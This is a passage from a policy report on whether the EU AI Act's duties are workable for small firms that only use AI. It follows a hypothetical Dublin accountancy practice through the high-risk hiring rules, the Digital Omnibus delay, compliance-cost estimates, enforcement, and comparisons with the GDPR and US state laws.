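The practice could not realistically meet a provider's duties. It would have to manage the system's risks throughout its life, test it against measures chosen in advance, write technical documentation and complete a conformity assessment, the formal check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. SMEs may use a simplified quality management system, but the practice would still need to know how the model was built and tested, and extra hours of work could not replace that information. The original supplier normally has to help a new provider with this, unless it clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The practice is most likely to become the provider in exactly that situation, so it probably could not count on the supplier's help.

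The practice can still use the chatbot for parts of hiring that don't involve judging applicants, such as writing a job description from the partners' requirements or drafting an email to confirm that an application has arrived. If the office manager then asks it which applicant best fits the description, the use is no longer a narrow procedural task.

### Buying a tool before the duties start

The Digital Omnibus postponed the rules on high-risk systems, which had been due to apply from August 2026.

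| Kind of system | Duties start | What this means for a firm that buys now |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as hiring, staff evaluation and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 | almost a year to prepare, with no Article 26 duties until then |
| products covered by the safety laws in Annex I | 2 August 2028 | about 20 months to prepare; the product's own safety law already applies |

Other laws still apply during the delay. A firm that uses AI to rank applicants must comply with the GDPR and discrimination law, and the ban on using AI to infer emotions at work already applies.

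The high-risk rules apply to a system first sold or put into service before the relevant start date only if its design changes significantly after that date. The European Parliament and Council explain that the date that counts is when the first unit of the same type and model went on sale. If a supplier first sold a CV-ranking product in 2026 and never changed its design, the practice could buy it in 2029 without taking on the duties in Article 26. The draft guidelines still give August 2026 as the cut-off because the Commission published them before the Omnibus became law.

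A small firm shouldn't rely on this exemption, because a software update could end it without the firm noticing. Suppliers update online software often, and customers can't see which updates change the design. According to the AI Act's recitals, a significant change means much the same as a "substantial modification". The Act defines that as a change that the provider's first conformity assessment didn't foresee and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Switching to a new underlying model might well be such a change.

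Before buying a tool with an Annex III use, the office manager should ask the supplier to confirm in writing:

- whether it considers the system high-risk, and if not, which exception it relies on
- when it first sold this version in the EU
- that it will give notice before any significant change to the design
- that it will supply instructions and logs by 2 December 2027.

If the practice signed a three-year contract in January 2027, more than two of those years would fall after the duties begin. It should either sign for one year at a time or insist on the right to leave if the supplier isn't ready.

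## Whether the EU's duties are workable for small firms

Most of the EU AI Act's duties are workable for a small firm that only uses AI. A short training session and a few hours of paperwork a year cover AI literacy, banned uses and labels. The duties for tools that rank or score people are harder to meet, because the firm depends on the supplier for much of the information it needs. The EU has given small firms a good deal of relief, but most of it helps companies that make AI.

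### Four tests

A duty is workable if a firm can tell that it applies, can afford to carry it out and can show that it has done so. It also has to protect someone, because otherwise even a cheap and simple duty wastes time. The table applies these four tests to a firm like the Dublin practice.

| Duty or situation | Can the firm tell? | Can it afford it? | Can it show it? | Whom does it protect? |
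|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI literacy | yes | yes | yes, with a one-page record | clients and staff, indirectly |
| Banned uses | usually | yes | yes | staff, and people in fake images |
| Labels on published content | usually | yes | yes, by keeping copies | readers and customers, modestly |
| Ranking people with a product made for it | if the supplier is open about the product's status | yes, but the work may exceed the time saved | only with the supplier's instructions and logs | applicants, tenants and borrowers |
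| Ranking people with a general chatbot | not reliably | not if the firm counts as the provider | not if the firm counts as the provider | applicants, mainly by putting firms off |

### Whether a firm can tell which duties apply

The practice's ten current and possible uses of AI involve few duties, but the partners would need to read several documents to find that out. The July 2026 law alone would hardly help them, since much of it consists of instructions such as "paragraph 2 is replaced by the following".

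The European Commission's main response is guidance. Its *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists eleven sets planned for 2026, including one on the duties of deployers and one on who is responsible along the supply chain. The set on transparency has been published, but the one on classifying high-risk systems was still a draft in early December. An office manager with 92 hours a year for all AI-related work can't read eleven sets of guidelines, so the value of the guidelines depends on someone condensing them into a page or two for each kind of firm.

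The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied the proposal for the Digital Omnibus, reports that 72% of businesses responding to one survey said the most helpful measure would be a central platform for all guidance and compliance tools. The Commission has since opened such a platform, along with a help desk.

That survey is weak evidence of how ready small firms are. Its respondents had signed the AI Pact, a voluntary scheme for organisations that want to prepare early, and nearly half had more than 750 staff. The published percentages are consistent with a sample of only 43, of which 22 had fewer than 250 staff. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) reports 106 replies to a separate consultation of SMEs, but that consultation covered the whole package of digital laws. Firms that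 volunteer for an AI scheme or answer a consultation on digital law probably know more about their duties than most.

Few firms in the OECD's platform survey saw digital laws as an obstacle, which could mean that the rules are clear or that most firms haven't looked at them.

### What the relief for small firms covers

The AI Act gives small firms several limited concessions but no general exemption. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council extended many of these concessions to small mid-caps, the firms just above the SME limits.

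| Relief | Article | Deployers | Providers | Small mid-caps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower maximum fines | 99(6), 99(6a) | yes | yes | yes, except for banned practices |
| Penalties that take account of a firm's economic viability | 99(1) | yes | yes | yes |
| Official help with AI literacy | 4(2) | yes | yes | not singled out |
| Guidelines that consider small firms' needs | 96 | yes | yes | yes |
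| Advice from national authorities, if they choose to give it | 70(8) | yes | yes | yes |
| Questionnaire for the fundamental rights assessment | 27(5) | yes, of any size | no | yes |
| Simplified technical documentation | 11(1) | no | yes | yes |
| Quality management in proportion to size | 17(2) | no | yes | yes |
| Simplified form of some quality management elements | 63 | no | yes, if independent of other companies | no |
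| Priority access to an EU test environment | 57(3a) | no | yes | yes |
| Testing under real conditions before sale | 60 | only as a provider's partner | yes, of any size | yes |

The lower fines help a deployer most. For breaching the duties on high-risk systems or labelling, a large company can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, while the practice can be fined at most €75,000.

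A growing firm can lose part of this protection suddenly. A medium-sized firm with a turnover of €50 million can be fined at most €3.5 million for a banned practice. If it grows into a small mid-cap, the maximum fine rises to €35 million, because the new cap for small mid-caps doesn't cover banned practices.

Apart from the caps, deployers mostly get advice. None of the concessions removes or shortens any of their duties because the firm is small. The questionnaire for fundamental rights assessments will save some work, but few small private firms have to carry one out.

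Providers get more practical help. The Commission has to design a short form for their technical documentation, and the outside bodies that assess AI products must accept it. Regulatory sandboxes let a company develop and test a system under an authority's supervision before selling it. Each member state must have access to at least one by 2 August 2027. The practice could use this help only if it started making AI products.

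The European Commission estimated that extending simplified quality management from micro-enterprises to all SMEs would help about 7,000 more companies. On the Commission's own assumptions, that is roughly 3% of the 211,000 or so SMEs with ten or more staff that use AI. The Commission also predicted that simpler documentation would help 1,250 small mid-caps and save €2.5 million a year. Its stated assumptions give only about 520 firms and €1 million, apparently because it forgot to multiply by the 41% of such firms that use AI.

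### Where the figure of hundreds of thousands of euros comes from

Debates about the AI Act often include alarming estimates of what it costs a small business. Most of those estimates go back to one study for the Commission, *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, by Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021). They listed the activities each proposed requirement would involve, estimated the time for each with standard tables from the German statistical office, and then checked the results with experts and industry.

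The researchers based their estimate on one AI product that cost €170,000 to develop. They estimated that meeting five requirements for it would cost €29,277, with individual requirements ranging from €2,763 for the rules on training data to €10,733 for robustness and accuracy. Companies would do some of this work anyway and would get faster at it, so the researchers expected the extra cost to be about 36% lower by 2025, or around €18,700.

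Certification would add to these costs. An outside examination of one product would cost €16,800 to €23,000. A company that chose to certify a quality management system, and had to build one from scratch, would pay €193,000 to €330,000 upfront and €71,400 a year to maintain it. Renda and colleagues left out the cost of outside legal advice, so a company without its own lawyer could pay more.

In July 2021 the Center for Data Innovation's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe* used the study to estimate that the Act would cost the whole economy €31 billion over five years. It also claimed that a small business would pay up to €400,000 in compliance costs for one high-risk product that needed a quality management system.

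CEPS, the think tank that had led the original study, objected. Its *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) explains that the €31 billion estimate probably came from applying the study's 17% compliance cost (€29,277 as a share of €170,000) to all AI spending, although the study assumed that only a tenth of AI systems would be high-risk. The €400,000 estimate probably added the highest cost of setting up a quality management system to a year's maintenance. CEPS accepted that this would be a serious expense for an SME, but only providers of high-risk AI need a quality management system, and many already have one.

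The Commission's own defence was weaker. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Commission staff said they had left quality management out of the impact assessment because most companies that make AI systems already had it. That may be true of an established maker of medical devices, but a start-up with six programmers probably has none. An EU official also told Tech Monitor that the €400,000 claim was false, partly because it came from the supporting study rather than the impact assessment, but that doesn't make the figure wrong.

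Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, calculated that a cost of €400,000 would reduce the average SME's profit by 40%, assuming a turnover of €10 million and a profit margin of 10%. That turnover is the upper limit for a small enterprise, and the average SME has only a handful of staff. The cost would therefore be far worse for a typical small provider than Voss suggested, though it is irrelevant to a typical small firm that buys its AI.

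Industry groups still cite the old figures. *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (Bonefeld-Dahl, 2026), which presents the case of the technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE, repeats the 2021 total in its headline. In late July 2026, ACT (2026), a trade group whose members include many small software developers, wrote that Commission assessments put the cost of compliance for one high-risk product at "hundreds of thousands of euros". The only cost of that size in the 2021 study's summary is for the quality management system, which a company can share among several products.

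The figure is a fair warning to a small company about to build its first high-risk product, but not to an accountancy practice considering whether to buy a recruitment tool. ACT is right that postponing the duties doesn't make them cheaper.

### What a firm that only uses AI would pay

Estimates for deployers are scarcer. Intellera (2022), a consultancy, tried to estimate the costs for SMEs, but relied on the same study of AI products. The UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* criticises that study for calculating only total costs, which could hide a heavier effect on SMEs. The criticism is a little harsh, since the study has a short chapter on SMEs, but that chapter is from 2021 and the law has changed a great deal since.

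The table separates the two roles. The deployer's hiring costs are illustrative and cover only the AI Act work estimated earlier for the Dublin practice, 17.5 hours in the first year and 11.5 in later years. The office manager's time costs €40 an hour, a rate the Commission uses for information workers, and the partner's costs €150.

| Work | Who pays | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| AI literacy, beyond training the firm would give anyway | deployers and providers | up to €1,000 a year on average |
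| AI Act duties for one recruitment product | deployer | €920 in the first year, then €570 a year |
| Five requirements for one high-risk product | provider | €29,277 before allowing for work it would do anyway |
| Outside examination of one product, where needed | provider | €16,800 to €23,000 |
| New quality management system | provider | €193,000 to €330,000, then €71,400 a year |

The European Commission's €1,000 estimate for AI literacy is little more than a guess. The Commission started from a survey in which 36% of respondents (apparently 13 out of 36) expected to pay between nothing and €10,000 a year. It then lowered the amount because large companies were overrepresented in the survey and many firms would train their staff even without a law.

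The practice would need its training session even without the law, so Article 4 mostly adds the half hour it takes to write the record.

Deployers may also pay indirectly, because suppliers can pass on their compliance costs. If a supplier spends €400,000 on compliance and has 2,000 customers, each customer's share is €200. With only 50 customers, the share is €8,000, and the supplier may drop the product instead. Small firms could therefore have fewer specialised tools available, even if their own duties cost little.

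Little of what the Commission expected the Digital Omnibus to save came from small deployers' high-risk duties. It estimated total savings of €297 million to €433 million a year. Of this, €223 million would come from abolishing firms' duty on AI literacy, but Parliament and the Council kept that duty in a softer form. Nearly all the rest, €68 million to €204 million, was extra cost that providers would avoid if the high-risk rules started only once technical standards were ready.

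That second amount depends on the assumption that missing standards would raise costs by 34%. This figure matches a calculation that counts the 40% of respondents who gave no estimate as expecting no increase. The average among the rest would be about 57%. The case for delay was therefore probably stronger than the Commission made it look, though the answers may have come from as few as nine companies.

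### Whether a firm can prove what it did

The practice can use its own records to show that it trained its staff and labelled its pictures. For a recruitment tool, it needs the supplier to provide instructions, logs and an explanation of why the product is or isn't high-risk. If the supplier doesn't respond, the practice can only refuse to buy the tool.

Late technical standards mainly affect providers, but they also affect deployers, because a supplier that doesn't yet know what counts as adequate logging can't promise a customer adequate logs. The European Parliament and Council acknowledged that late standards and late national preparations had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

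ACT also warns that too few bodies can carry out outside assessments. This matters for AI in products such as medical devices, but it should hardly delay recruitment or credit tools, because biometric systems are currently the only Annex III category for which the law provides codes for designating such bodies.

An official form would help deployers prove compliance more than another set of guidelines would. SME providers will have a short form that assessors must accept, but a small firm that deploys a recruitment tool has no equivalent. The Commission could design a two-page record for deployers, with one page for the supplier to fill in and one for the firm. If national authorities agreed to accept it as a sufficient first answer, the firm would know when it had done enough.

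### Whether the duties protect anyone

When software wrongly rejects an applicant, that person loses the same chance of a job whether the employer has 25 staff or 25,000. Micro and small firms also employ 80 million people in the EU, so exempting firms with fewer than 50 staff would leave a very large number of hiring decisions outside the Act's rules.

Some duties protect people more than others. Reading some low-ranked CVs could save a good candidate from rejection, and applicants who get a notice know there is something to question. Labelling a picture of invented accountants does much less good. AI literacy training helps only if it changes how people work. The European Commission concluded in November 2025 that the literacy duty wasn't achieving its objective. That judgement was hasty, because the duty had applied for only nine months and many countries had nobody ready to enforce it.

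Rights also do little for people who don't know about them. The same Commission document discusses a 2019 EU law to protect businesses, especially small ones, that sell through online platforms. After three years, many of these businesses and platforms were unaware of the law, compliance was poor, and hardly anyone had complained. The Commission has since proposed to repeal most of it, mainly because newer laws overlap with it. The AI Act's rules on hiring could fail in the same way if applicants never notice the sentence about AI in a job advert.

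### Who would check

National authorities supervise ordinary deployers, and many countries were slow to set them up. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council gave this delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. Member states had told the Commission that they were short of money and suitably skilled staff, for whom they compete with private employers.

Several countries have also divided the work among many bodies. Ireland's general procedure covers eleven authorities. In the AI Pact survey, 57% of respondents expected such fragmentation to cause them difficulty. One authority might handle a complaint about the practice's hiring and another a complaint about its client data.

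Probably no authority has yet fined a small deployer under the AI Act, because the heaviest duties haven't started and the labelling duties are only four months old. But data protection authorities have had the power since 2018 to act against a small firm that mishandles personal data, including with AI.

Routine inspections will probably be rare even later. About 330,000 EU firms with ten or more staff used AI in 2025, if the official figure of 20% is right. Suppose the EU had 100 inspectors who each checked one of these firms a week for 46 weeks a year. Each firm would then be inspected about once every 72 years. Most cases against small deployers will therefore have to start with a complaint from an applicant, an employee or a competitor.

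Weak enforcement mainly helps careless small firms. An inspector is unlikely to visit either a practice that spends 17.5 hours in the first year on the AI Act duties for its recruitment tool or a competitor that spends none.

### What the GDPR suggests, and where the comparison fails

The EU has already applied one demanding digital law, the GDPR, to firms of every size. When it took effect in 2018, it exempted organisations with fewer than 250 staff from keeping records of how they process personal data, unless the processing was regular or risky, or involved sensitive data. Every employer runs a payroll regularly, so the exemption would have helped small employers very little. Such an exemption can be worse than none, because an owner may hear about the headcount limit and miss the exceptions.

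The costs of the GDPR for businesses were also unclear from the start. Voss points out that the Commission's impact assessment included what companies would save from having one set of rules across the EU, but not what they would spend to comply. The original assessment of the AI Act likewise didn't cover the AI literacy duty, because Parliament and the Council added it after the Commission had made its proposal.

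Encouragingly, most Austrian firms with AI guidelines covered data protection or the legal framework in them, so firms may have learned from the GDPR to consider data protection when they write rules.

Costs under the GDPR are a poor guide to what a small deployer will pay under the AI Act, but they may be a better guide for a small provider. A firm can't avoid the GDPR, because it can't operate without the personal data of its staff and customers, but it can avoid the AI Act's heaviest duties by reading CVs itself instead of using AI to screen them. Most duties under the GDPR fall on the firm that decides why and how to use the data, whereas the AI Act puts most of the work for a high-risk product on the company that makes it.

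### Exemptions by size in the United States

Colorado once had the best-known exemption for small deployers. Its 2024 AI Act exempted deployers with fewer than 50 full-time staff from some of its duties. The Act regulated high-risk systems in much the same areas as the EU's Act, including employment, lending and housing.

Colorado has since dropped that exemption. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) reports that the governor signed a replacement law, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) notes that the new law does not exempt small businesses that deploy AI, and GLACIS (2026), a compliance vendor, confirms that the 50-employee limit is gone. Because Colorado replaced the 2024 law before its main duties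 took effect, nobody can say how well the exemption would have worked.

Colorado removed the exemption but also made the duties much lighter. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins (2026), deployers no longer have a general duty of care or need a risk management programme or impact assessments. They must notify people before using a covered tool, explain decisions that go against them, and respect a limited set of rights. The law covers employees and job applicants. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) links the change to wider worries about overregulating AI, and cites the EU's delay as another sign of them.

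A 25-person accountancy practice in Denver would therefore have fewer duties than a large company under the old law, but the same duties under the new one. Its applicants would probably be better off with the explanation the new law requires than with an impact assessment they never see. But they would no longer be protected by a requirement that employers look for discrimination before it happens, although ordinary discrimination law still applies.

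California's privacy law measures size differently. It covers businesses that have annual revenue above about $26.6 million, handle the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earn at least half their revenue from selling or sharing such information. The state's rules on automated decisions, including in hiring, apply to the same businesses from January 2027. An American firm the size of the Dublin practice would normally be exempt.

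Exempting firms based on how many people their software affects makes more sense than exempting them based on staff size, because a company with ten employees can run software that scores a million people. This kind of exemption protects the public from large-scale errors, but the 160 people who apply each year for four vacancies at a small practice would still have to rely on other laws.

### Exemptions, full duties or the middle course

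The case for exempting small firms rests on fixed costs. The practice has to read the supplier's instructions, train two people and write a notice whether it receives 160 applications a year or 4,000. A large employer spreads that work over thousands of decisions, while the practice spends more time on compliance than the tool saves. Small firms are therefore likely to go without the benefits that large firms get from AI.

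But not all business groups want an exemption. The president of SMEunited, an association of small-business organisations, welcomed the delay because SMEs need "clear rules and adapted tools" before they start work on compliance, according to EUbusiness' *SMEunited commends pragmatic approach in the Digital Package to ensure SME readiness* (2025). ACT similarly complains that the final law changed the legal text but brought few of the templates and practical tools ACT had asked for. Bonefeld-Dahl wanted relief for makers of machines and medical devices, who already follow strict safety rules. Parliament and the Council met part of that demand by moving AI in machinery to the law on machinery.

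Rights and consumer groups focus on the person affected by the decision. Someone rejected for a flat by an algorithm can't see how it works, may never learn that it was used, and didn't agree to fewer rights by applying to a small landlord. In the Commission's consultations, consumer associations and other campaign groups also opposed delaying the Act because that could discourage companies from investing in compliance. A supplier that spent money to be ready for August 2026 has lost some of its advantage over one that waited.

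Independent critics have questioned how the EU made the changes. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) argues that the Commission presented substantive changes as technical ones and that its savings estimates were one-sided. Skiotytė's study for the European Parliament, *A Digital Omnibus*, likewise distinguishes real administrative simplification from changes to people's safeguards. The Commission had decided against a full impact assessment because, it said, there were no meaningful policy options to compare. That is hard to accept for a proposal that would have abolished firms' AI literacy duty.

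The Commission has tried to compromise between these positions by keeping the duties on high-risk systems but postponing them, simplifying some of the paperwork and promising guidance. This fits a broader target, described in the European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025), of cutting administrative burdens by at least 25%, and by 35% for SMEs, by the end of 2029. At its best, the compromise gives small employers more time and help while job applicants keep the same protection wherever they apply.

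The middle course seems better than an exemption by headcount, which would fail the people the rules exist to protect. But so far it has mostly just given ordinary small deployers more time to comply. Such a firm would gain more from a clear answer on when using a chatbot makes it a provider, an official two-page record for deployers, and a rule requiring suppliers to state a product's legal status before they sell it. If the Commission and member states provide these before December 2027, a small firm could realistically comply. If they don't, the sensible choice for a firm with 160 applicants a year is to keep reading the CVs itself instead of using AI to screen them.
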